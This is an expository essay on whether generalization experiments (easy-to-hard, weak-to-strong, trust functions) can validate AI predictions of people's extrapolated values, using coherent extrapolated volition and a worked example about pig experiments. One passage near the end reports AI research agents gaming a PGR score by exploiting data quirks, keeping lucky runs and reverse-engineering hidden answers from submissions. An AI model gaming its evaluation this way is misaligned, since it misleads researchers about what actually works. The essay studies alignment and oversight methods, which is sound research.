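# Missing ground truth for deep reflection: what generalization experiments can show about extrapolated values

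## Background on generalization experiments and extrapolated values

Extrapolated endorsement is what a person would approve of after a stated process of learning and reflection. Some researchers have proposed that a highly capable AI system should act on people's extrapolated endorsement rather than simply on what they ask for today. Nobody can observe what a person would approve of after centuries of thought, so the system would have to infer it from judgments people can give now.

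In separate experiments on a seemingly similar problem, researchers train an AI model on easy questions, or on answers that contain mistakes, and measure how well it does on harder questions. Good scores might be a reason to trust a model that reasons from people's present judgments to their extrapolated ones. But the researchers could compute those scores only because they had the correct answers to the harder questions, and it is not obvious that questions about extrapolated endorsement have correct answers.

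### Labels, test sets and ground truth

In supervised learning, the most common way of training a model to sort or predict things, each training example comes with a label, which is the answer for that example. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a spam filter, where the label on each email is "spam" or "not spam". Training adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels.

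A model that gives the correct answers for its training emails may only have memorized them. Developers therefore test the finished model on a second batch of emails, the test set, which they kept out of training. Held-out answers are the correct answers that developers withhold from the model during training and later use to score it. A model that does well on the test set has generalized, which Google defines as making correct predictions on data it has not seen before.

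Ground truth is the set of correct answers against which developers score a model's outputs. In Google's example, a model predicts whether a first-year university student will graduate within six years, and the ground truth is whether the student did. Labels often match the ground truth, but they can be wrong, as when a clerk marks a genuine email as spam. A developer who scores a spam filter against the clerk's labels learns how well it agrees with the clerk, but has to check the emails to learn how often it is right.

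### Easy to hard, and weak to strong

In an ordinary test, the held-out questions resemble the training questions. Two lines of research deliberately remove that resemblance or make the labels worse, because the researchers expect that people will soon want help with questions they cannot label well.

The first concerns easy-to-hard generalization, which is good performance on hard questions after training only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied it with school and college questions. In one of their setups, a model is given worked arithmetic problems that take two or three steps and then tested on one that takes eight. They studied this because labels for hard questions are expensive and often wrong. They note that on some specialized physics problems, people who hold or are studying for a PhD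 can get as many as 40% wrong. Here, the easy tier means the questions that a supervisor can label reliably, and the hard tier means the questions on which the model is then tested.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels outperforms that supervisor. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper whose tasks included chess puzzles. In that task, the researchers train a small model to solve puzzles, which it does not do very well. They then train a much larger model on the small model's answers to new puzzles, including the mistakes. The larger model could learn to reproduce those mistakes, but if it solves more puzzles than the small model did, it has generalized from weak to strong.

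The small model in this setup stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system more capable than its supervisors. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety. They hope that poor supervision might still be enough, because a large model has already acquired many abilities in pretraining, the initial phase in which it learns from a huge body of text. The supervisor then only has to bring out an ability the model already has, rather than teach it the task.

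Easy-to-hard generalization experiments train a model on correct labels for questions that are easier than the ones that matter. Weak-to-strong experiments can use the questions that matter, but some of the training labels are false.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for an AI system that acts on extrapolated endorsement is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what was then the Singularity Institute, set it out in a 2004 essay.

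*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred said but does not really help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. To find a person's volition, the helper needs a process that starts from the actual person and arrives at what a better-informed version of that person would choose. Such a process is generally called an idealization procedure. It involves informing, reasoning and revising, and is supposed to turn present attitudes into idealized ones.

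CEV applies this to humanity as a whole. The system would try to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Fred and the boxes illustrate knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants an elaborate contraption for fetching a banana but would see a much simpler one after another week of thought. To illustrate being closer to the person one wishes to be, he imagines that Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. CEV includes growing up together because people form their views in company, and a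 model of a person reasoning alone would leave that out.

The word "coherent" restricts the system to acting where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, though it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to keep track of how uncertain the result was ("spread"), how far it contradicted itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). At a short distance the person would readily agree once someone explained the result, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. If spread and muddle grew too large, the system was supposed to stop rather than guess.

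Yudkowsky remarked in the essay that it was already obsolete, and he meant CEV as a first step that people's extrapolated wishes could replace. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares the process to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

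One reason to aim at these hypothetical wishes rather than people's actual ones is that, as in the diamond example, present wishes can rest on factual mistakes, which people are usually glad to have corrected. Yudkowsky's more ambitious reason is moral change. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and he suggests that some present practice, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages, may look just as bad to later generations. A powerful system that served only the wishes of its own time could make such a practice permanent. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, argues that it is better to build a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection than to have its designers decide what is right and program it in, because the latter would run into both philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties.

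Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticize this aim in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They reject the idea that beneath people's disagreements lies some objective that everyone's better self would endorse. In their view, societies work because they have ways of managing conflicts that argument cannot remove. Yudkowsky himself thought that a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. He held that an AI system calls for different precautions.

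Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was first conceived for hypothetical AI systems, but Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested using language models to build towards it. Leike also co-authored the weak-to-strong generalization paper that OpenAI published later that year.

### One person's view about pigs

To see what extrapolation would involve, suppose that a librarian named Ruth thinks it is fine for laboratories to use pigs in medical experiments as long as the research could save human lives. She has never looked into the matter, and she assumes that the pigs are unconscious throughout.

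Now suppose she spends a week on it. She reads descriptions of experiments, some studies of what pigs can learn and feel, and a few chapters of moral philosophy on each side. She talks to a surgeon and to a campaigner against animal research. Afterwards she says that such experiments are acceptable only for fatal diseases, and only where no other method would do. Some of this change came from learning that the pigs in several of the experiments were awake. In this she is like Fred when he learns which box holds the diamond. The rest came from her deciding that a pig's pain matters more than she had allowed, which is harder to describe as correcting a factual mistake.

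The last view is the one Ruth would hold after many copies of her had thought for a thousand years. The copies would start with her memories and temperament, have access to everything anyone ever finds out about pigs, pain and consciousness, and argue with one another for as long as they found it useful. They might end up condemning every experiment of this kind, or they might return to something close to her first opinion for reasons Ruth today could not follow.

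The week is an example of mild reflection, which a real person can carry out and report on. The thousand years are an example of deep reflection, which no real person can carry out. Even if Ruth gave up her job and studied animal ethics for ten years, that would be mild reflection, because someone could ask her at the end what she thought. This distinction differs slightly from Yudkowsky's "distance", which depends on how hard the conclusion would be to explain to the present person. A thousand years of thought could, in principle, end in a conclusion that Ruth would accept in five minutes, but no one could find that out by waiting for her to finish.

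### The analogy and the objection to it

A system that acts on extrapolated endorsement has to carry human judgments into cases that no human has judged. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, calls this ability value generalisation and considers it vital for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The easy-to-hard experiments suggest an argument that a model could acquire the ability from ordinary human data:

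1. Developers collect the views that Ruth and many other people reach after mild reflection, on pigs and on a wide range of other subjects. These views serve as labels, and together they make up the easy tier.
2. The developers train a model on them. They can also test it in the usual way, by holding back some people's conclusions and checking whether the model predicts them.
3. They then ask the model what Ruth would endorse after deep reflection. Questions of this kind are the hard tier.
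4. In the experiments, models trained on an easy tier have done well on a hard tier.
5. So if the model succeeds on mild reflection, the developers have some reason to trust its answers about deep reflection.

The question about pigs may be worded the same way in both tiers, but the answer assumes a different amount of reflection in each. "What would Ruth approve of after a week?" and "What would Ruth approve of after a thousand years?" are separate questions, and a correct answer to one may be wrong for the other.

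Another version of the argument, based on weak-to-strong generalization, treats Ruth's opinion at the end of the week as a flawed attempt at the question her copies would spend a thousand years on. Ruth is the weak supervisor, and the hope is that a strong model trained on her opinions would learn what she was trying to get right without learning her errors.

Neither Hase and colleagues nor Burns and colleagues set out to measure deep reflection. Hase and colleagues used science questions, arithmetic and general-knowledge trivia, so applying their results to extrapolated values requires a further inference, and the objection is to that inference.

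The objection is that deep reflection may have no answer key, unlike the hard tier in the experiments. An eight-step arithmetic problem has a correct result, which the researchers know when they score the model. Burns and colleagues point out that no one will have access to ground truth for tasks that only superhuman models can solve and that humans cannot evaluate. They still use ground truth in their experiments so that they can tell whether their methods work.

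Nobody has an answer key for Ruth's thousand-year view either. There may be a fact about what her copies would conclude that no one will ever learn, or the question may be indeterminate, with no single correct answer. If the copies reached a different verdict after reading the same books in a different order, or after following different rules for settling their disputes, there might be nothing to make one verdict Ruth's own and the other a mistake.

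The usual notion of a hard question does not cover that second possibility. Hase and colleagues say a question can be hard because, among other reasons, people of similar expertise disagree about the solution, but they add that these people agree that an objective solution exists. A question about deep reflection might not meet that condition. If it does not, a model's answer could be neither right nor wrong, and Ruth's case would have no equivalent of a good score on eight-step arithmetic.

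## How the experiments use answers to the hard questions

Researchers need the correct answer to an eight-step arithmetic problem to mark a model's attempt at it. They also use correct answers earlier in an experiment to train a weak supervisor, measure how well the strong model could have done with perfect labels, choose between training methods, decide when to stop training, and sometimes decide which questions count as hard. Researchers who repeated the experiments with questions about deep reflection would need a substitute for correct answers in most of these uses.

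### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues train the weak supervisor on correct answers to half of a dataset. Its predictions for the other half become the weak labels for the larger model, the strong student. They also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct answers, which means training the pretrained model further on one particular task. This copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do at the task.

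All three models then answer the same held-out questions, and the researchers mark them against the ground truth. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 percentage points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the weak labels had worked as well as correct ones, and 0 if the student had done no better than its supervisor.

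One of the paper's side experiments, on image recognition, shows how much the ceiling affects PGR. The supervisor is AlexNet, an old image classifier that labels 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reaches 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 63.7%, which gives a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reaches 64.2%, but its ceiling is 74.9%, so its PGR is 42%. The stronger student improves on AlexNet by almost twice as much but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

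Now suppose the researchers lose the answers to the hard questions. They can still collect every model's responses, but they cannot score them for accuracy. Without the 60%, 75% and 90% figures, they cannot calculate the top or the bottom of the fraction. They also cannot train the ceiling model, since it learns from correct labels. Only the weak supervisor would be easy to replace, because in real use the supervisor is a person.

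Counting how often the student agrees with its supervisor, which the researchers could still do, would be a bad substitute. If the supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right, a student that copies its every answer agrees with it 100 times and has a PGR of 0, while a student that answers everything correctly agrees with it only 60 times. Ranking students by agreement would put the copy first and penalize the better student for each of the supervisor's mistakes it didn't repeat.

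Burns and colleagues found that students do copy their supervisors' mistakes. Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. To see that, the researchers had to look separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong, which required the correct answers.

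### Choosing methods, stopping points and hard questions

The obvious way to choose among training methods is to see which gets the most answers right. Burns and colleagues report that they scored student models against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. They kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of this process. This protects against methods that happen to suit only a few datasets, but correct answers still helped them select their final methods.

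Researchers can also use the answers to decide when to stop training. With a much weaker supervisor, a student often improves for a while and then gets worse as it starts to learn the supervisor's errors. If training stops when accuracy on the correct answers is highest, PGR on the language tasks is 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. It is 10 points higher than if training stops when the student best matches the weak labels, a rule that doesn't require the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call the first rule "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method, but the 10-point difference is a rough measure of how much PGR is lost when the correct answers are unavailable.

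The same issue comes up, less visibly, in experiments that keep hard answers out of training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models with solutions to easier competition mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, they saved several versions of each model. They reported the version that did best on 500 validation problems from all difficulty levels, including the hard ones. This probably had little effect on the results, since choosing among several saved versions gives a model little opportunity to absorb the answers. But researchers couldn't choose a version this way if the hard problems had no known solutions.

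Researchers sometimes need correct answers even to say which questions are hard. Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Some depend on the correct answer, such as its length, the number of steps in the worked solution, and a measure based on how much probability a set of models gives to the correct label. Others, such as school grade and the length of the question, do not. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that gets it right, provided that all the larger models they tried get it right too. Their chess puzzles have difficulty ratings from a website where people try to solve them, and those ratings depend on checking people's attempts against the solution.

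Only the sorting would be easy in Ruth's case, since anyone can tell a week of reflection from a thousand years of it without knowing what she would conclude after either.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to give the best first move, and comparisons between chatbot replies. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess,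 PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. The chatbot comparisons gave the worst results, with a PGR of roughly 10%.

A positive PGR does not always mean that the supervision helped. A large model may already do better than the small one with no task-specific training at all, and in chess some students that learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did untrained. For this reason, Hase and colleagues measured progress from a different starting point. They defined the supervision gap recovered as

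SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

where all three terms are accuracies of the same model on hard questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on nothing. The word "hard" in the denominator refers to a model that learned from correct answers to hard questions, so this formula needs the hard-tier answers for training as well as for marking, just as PGR does.

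SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across their four datasets, and ten easy examples in the prompt were often enough to achieve this. SGR fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. A model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions with examples from eighth-grade science, but 57% with examples from third grade. Burns and colleagues saw a sharper drop in chess, where models trained only on very easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones but did no better than untrained models, or slightly worse, on the hardest.

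Hase and colleagues also tested what happens when hard training labels contain errors. When 20% of the hard labels and 10% of the easy ones were wrong, training on the easy questions was the better choice. This is close to the situation that motivates this line of research, but the experimenters introduced the errors into the training labels deliberately and still had reliable answers for the test. They acknowledge that they could study only datasets that people had already labeled reliably, and that their results may not carry over to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

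Sun and colleagues used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Training used the problems and solutions from levels 1 to 3 (the easy tier), but only the questions from levels 4 and 5 (the hard tier). The researchers thought that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so they trained a second model to judge solutions to easy problems and then had it judge attempts at hard ones. Using these judgments as rewards modestly raised a small model's accuracy on hard problems, from 12.2% to 14.9% with one set of training solutions and from 14.9% to 16.0% with another.

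A similar model trained on solutions from all five levels solved only 13.7% of the hard problems. It was supposed to show the best achievable performance, but models trained only on easy solutions did better. Sun and colleagues chose not to report PGR or SGR because of results like this. Both formulas assume that a model trained on correct hard labels does about as well as a model can. When that is false, a score of 100% has no clear meaning.

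### How Burns and colleagues limit their own analogy

Hase et al. and Sun et al. mostly discuss limits on how far their results apply. Burns et al. also list ways their experiments differ from the problem they want to solve.

The first concerns imitation. The researchers' strong models had not learned in pretraining to predict a small language model's answers, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Such a model might easily learn to reproduce its human supervisor's answers, errors included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers added the weak model's answer to the text of every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

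A related experiment varied the kind of error in the labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random, students became far more accurate than the labels, because random errors form no pattern to learn. When the errors came from a supervisor that the student could easily simulate, the student hardly improved on it. If Ruth undervalues a pig's pain because of a settled habit of thought, her mistakes are presumably of the second kind.

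Burns and colleagues call their second concern pretraining leakage. Their strong models' training text contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. An ability beyond any human's would not appear in that text in the same way. Burns and colleagues expect both problems to make the results look better than they should.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is part of a wider plan to align a model well enough that it can do alignment research, and an appendix lists the plan's assumptions. One is that such a model can avoid catastrophic outcomes before anyone has solved "hard philosophical questions of human values". Another is that the model will have some useful concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Extrapolated endorsement therefore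 appears in the paper as an assumption, and none of the experiments measures it.

### More recent results

Later work has pulled in two directions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which appeared at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, found that transfer between difficulty levels is often limited. They doubted that human judgments of difficulty are the right measure for language models, so they took the recorded results of thousands of models on six datasets and estimated difficulty from those. Their method comes from educational testing and gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, such that

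probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. This calculation uses a table of right and wrong answers, so the sorting of questions here depends entirely on the answer key.

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Models did best on groups next to the one they had trained on, and the benefit shrank with distance. When the distance was large, training sometimes made a model worse. The researchers also found that the usual human measures of difficulty were mostly poor predictors of difficulty for models. For example, the number of steps in a solution had a correlation with their measure of model difficulty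 of 0.49 on one set of arithmetic problems and −0.08 on the MATH problems.

This partly contradicts Hase and colleagues, who found that model accuracy declines along every human measure they tried. But the two groups report different things. SGR compares training on easy questions with training on hard ones, and it can be high even if neither helps much. Kordi and colleagues measured how much a model improves compared with the same model before training, and they started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, which leaves less for easy examples to bring out. Both groups found that transfer weakens as the gap between training and test questions grows.

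The most favorable results come from *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). The researchers start from the idea that a student needs only those of its supervisor's labels that are likely to be correct. A trust function is a small neural network that reads the supervisor's internal activity while the supervisor answers a question and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers keep the labels with the highest estimates and train the student on those.

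In one experiment on factual multiple-choice questions, the supervisor was right 43.1% of the time. A larger model that scored 73.8% without training reached 80.9% after training on the supervisor's filtered labels, almost the same as the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. Across the mathematics experiments, the students recovered about 90% of the benefit of correct labels. In chess, the results varied by model family. The weakest supervisor found the best move in 6.9% of puzzles, and a student trained on its filtered answers found it in 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for a student trained on the dataset's own solutions.

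The trust function has to learn from correct answers, though not necessarily to the questions of interest. For mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on the MATH dataset and applied it to a supervisor's attempts at a different set of problems. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. They say the need for labeled data limits the method where there is no ground truth.

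Their chess results also show that an answer key can be wrong. The researchers took moves that the trust function rated highly but the dataset marked as mistakes, and evaluated them with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Many of these moves were better than the official solution. The researchers could discover this only because chess has a more reliable way to evaluate moves than the dataset.

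In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the task of raising PGR. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings with one another. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

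This study relies on the answer key more than any of the earlier ones. The researchers removed the labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents could submit predictions to an outside server as often as they liked and get a PGR score back. They used these scores to decide which ideas to keep, so the test questions also guided the search. The agents also found ways to game the score. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data, some kept whichever run happened to score well, and some worked out individual hidden answers from the scores they received. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and they concluded that methods found this way need testing on completely separate datasets.

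Their own tests gave mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. A method that had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78 produced an improvement of half a percentage point on Anthropic's production training system, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that the method could still work and that they had not found a good way to bring out what the larger model had learned. In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up on failures such as deception and sycophancy, in which the ceiling is a perfect score on a benchmark. This means no ceiling model has to be trained, but someone still has to decide what counts as a perfect score.

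All six studies score their models against known answers. The table lists the other uses they make of them.

| Study | Tasks | Uses of correct answers besides scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Language tasks, chess, chatbot preferences | Training the supervisor, setting the ceiling, choosing methods, sorting questions |
| Hase and colleagues | Science, arithmetic, trivia | Setting the ceiling, some measures of difficulty |
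| Sun and colleagues | Mathematics, some programming | Training comparison models on hard problems, choosing which saved version to report |
| Kordi and colleagues | Science, mathematics, general reasoning | Sorting questions, training on the harder groups |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Factual questions, mathematics, chess | Training the trust function, training comparison models |
| Wen and colleagues | Chatbot preferences, mathematics, programming | Training the supervisor, setting the ceiling, guiding the agents' search |

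### What counts as correct in the preference task

Most of these tasks have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Examples include whether a chess move leads to a forced win and whether a program passes its tests. The paper *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, and describes mathematics as an exceptional case in which that gap can disappear.

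Four of the 22 datasets that Burns and colleagues use as language tasks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. In one of the four, the task is to judge whether someone's excuse for not doing something is valid. The paper's charts identify datasets only by number, in a random order, so readers cannot tell whether weak-to-strong generalization worked better or worse on moral questions than on the rest.

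The comparisons between chatbot replies are therefore the closest thing to a test on values. Each item consists of a conversation, two possible replies, and a record of which one a human labeler preferred. AI companies use such data to train reward models, which predict people's preferences and then help train the chatbot. The reply the labeler chose counts as the correct answer. If the labeler was persuaded by a confident reply that contained a false claim, a student that detected the false claim and picked the other reply would be marked wrong.

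In the preference task, then, the labeler's choice is the ground truth, and the flawed label is a small model's guess at that choice. Ruth's own opinion was the flawed label in the argument about deep reflection. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student had learned to predict people's choices as well as a model trained on them directly, but it would not show that the student had improved on them. To test that, the researchers would need a better way to evaluate replies than the labelers' choices, as Stockfish was a better way to evaluate chess moves than the dataset.

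Even this more limited kind of transfer was hard to get at first. Burns and colleagues report that PGR was typically 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. That training and the "cheating" stopping rule together brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. Burns and colleagues did not know why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks and listed this as a question for future work.

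Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on preference data, so one can no longer say the approach fails on this kind of task, at least for the small open models they used. But the agents used a score to guide their work at every step. Wen and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong supervision is unusual in alignment research because its results can be graded, and they suggest that a general solution would help with problems whose results cannot. They would be unable to use PGR to check whether the solution had worked on those problems.

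## Withheld, late, unobtainable and nonexistent answers

Researchers may be unable to grade an answer for several reasons. Someone may have the correct answer and be keeping it back, or it may depend on an event next year. In other cases the evidence has gone for good, or there was never a single answer to find. There are five cases to separate:

- A withheld answer is one that somebody has and keeps from the model, as in a test set.
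- A late answer will become available at some point, as with a forecast.
- An unobtainable answer exists, but nobody can get hold of it. Many lost historical facts are like this.
- A question has several equally good answers if it is vague or leaves something out, so that more than one reply is correct.
- An undecided question has no answer until someone makes a decision.

Undecided questions and questions with several equally good answers are indeterminate. Questions whose answers are withheld, late or unobtainable each have a single correct answer, whether or not anyone can see it.

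### Examples of the five cases

The experiments on easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization all used withheld answers, as did a study in solar cell research. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) computed correct answers from 45,441 experimental records and used them to score 4,530 answers written by language models. Language models also judged these answers. When the judges could not see the computed answers, the strongest ones' agreement score fell to 0.557, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Giving them relevant passages to read barely helped. The researchers could measure this decline because they still had the computed answers.

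Forecasting research depends on late answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, test AI systems only on questions about future events, whose answers are unknown when a system submits its forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists horizons for the benchmark from 7 to 3,650 days, so an answer can take up to ten years to arrive. Researchers who do not want to wait can run a backtest, in which the system forecasts events that have already happened. The method in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lets a system search the web but screens each page by its publication date, so that the system cannot look up the result.

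*A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, a teaching guide to an article by the philosopher Michael Dummett, gives an example of an unobtainable answer. Two young princes died in the Tower of London in the fifteenth century. The main suspects are Richard III and the man who became Henry VII, but too little evidence survives to say which of them was guilty. Most people would still say that there is a true account of the deaths.

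People can easily misjudge which answers are unobtainable. The philosopher Derek Turner predicted that scientists would probably never learn the colors of dinosaurs, but they later worked out some of the colors from the microscopic structure of fossil feathers. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), Turner found it hard to state a policy that would have ruled out his mistaken prediction without being too conservative. Forecasters have the opposite problem when an answer they expected never arrives. *CruxBench* (2026) examined 50 forecasting questions that its researchers had been unable to resolve, and found that half had failed because the necessary data were unstable, inaccessible or not detailed enough.

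Some questions have several equally good answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch person might know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues count a model's answer as correct if it is right on at least one reasonable reading of the question. Suppose that 20 questions on a 100-question test have two correct answers, but the answer key lists only one for each. A model that always gives the unlisted answer to those 20 and gets the rest right would score 80% under ordinary scoring, even though all of its answers are correct.

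One could fix the Cheesehead question by adding detail, for example by asking how a Dutch audience would take the remark. Vagueness is harder to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* asks whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. No further facts about the man would settle this. A speaker could stipulate that "decapitate" means to remove a head, but that would replace the question with a different one in the same words.

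As an example of an undecided question, suppose the library where Ruth works starts lending sewing machines, and a borrower returns one three days late. The library has a fine for late books but has never set one for sewing machines, so there is no correct answer to how much the borrower owes. If the director now sets the fine at two dollars a day, the correct answer becomes six dollars because the director chose that rate. Someone could have forecast the director's choice, and that forecast would have had a late answer. But it would have been a forecast about the director, and before the choice the borrower did not owe six dollars or any other amount.

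### A case that is hard to place

The guide to Dummett's article also discusses someone who dies without ever having been in danger. A realist about bravery thinks that she either was or was not brave, even though nobody can find out which, so the answer is unobtainable. An anti-realist may think that being brave consists in behaving bravely when in danger. On that view, it was neither true nor false that she was brave. They can agree about everything that happened in her life and still disagree about whether the question has an answer.

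People have a similar disagreement about vague words. Epistemicism, one of the theories covered by the handbook chapter *Vagueness*, is the view that a word such as "heap" has a sharp boundary and that people don't know where it is. If that is true, many questions that seem to have several equally good answers have one unobtainable answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against calling a question indeterminate too soon, because people then stop looking for the answer. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds as if it has no definite answer.

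Ruth's thousand-year view and the untested person's bravery both concern how someone would respond to conditions she never meets.

### What a procedure would output, and whether it has authority

The phrase "what Ruth would endorse" combines two questions. The first is what Ruth would say after following a stated procedure, such as reading certain things and talking to certain people. The second is whether that answer has authority for her, meaning that she has good reason to go by it rather than by what she thinks now.

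Suppose that Ruth could spend her week of reflection either at a research farm, feeding and handling pigs that will soon be used in experiments, or in a children's hospital, with families who are hoping for a treatment that came out of such experiments. Suppose also that a very accurate model correctly predicts that she would condemn the experiments after a week at the farm and defend them after a week at the hospital. Then both questions about output have answers, and Ruth could learn them from the model this afternoon without spending a week in either place.

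She would still have to work out which of the two verdicts to go by, if either. She might think the farm would teach her something about pigs that she cannot learn from books. Or she might think that after a week of feeding any animal she would be too fond of it to judge fairly. Actually going would not help much, because after a week at either the farm or the hospital she would probably say that it had opened her eyes.

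It is sometimes easier to settle which opinion has authority. Ruth had an obvious reason to prefer her new opinion where it corrected her mistaken belief that the pigs were unconscious, but a less obvious one where she had only come to give their pain more weight.

The authority question could fall under any of several cases, depending on what ethics is like. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, a procedure has authority to the extent that it reliably finds them. There could be a correct answer about whether a week on a farm is reliable, but one that nobody can obtain. If there are no such facts, authority might depend on Ruth's own standards for good reflection. Those standards might favor the farm, or they might be too vague to favor either place. She might also have no standards that apply, in which case the question would be undecided until she made up her mind.

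### From an hour to a thousand years

The output question is easiest to classify for short periods. If Ruth spent an hour yesterday reading about pig experiments and then told the developers what she thought, they have an answer they can withhold from a model. If she is going to do it tomorrow, the answer is late. The same is true of a week, provided somebody has specified what she will do during it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for forecasting questions, which covers whether the key terms are well defined and whether a technicality could make the question resolve against its spirit. "What will Ruth think after a week of reflection?" would fail on the first point because it has at least two equally good answers, one for the farm and one for the hospital.

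Even with a fixed program, Ruth can come to the subject fresh only once. If she visits the farm first, she can no longer visit the hospital without having seen the farm. The conclusion she would have drawn from the hospital alone is then unobtainable, assuming there is one. Developers could send similar people to each place and compare the two groups, which would give them a good idea of the average effect but not of the effect on Ruth.

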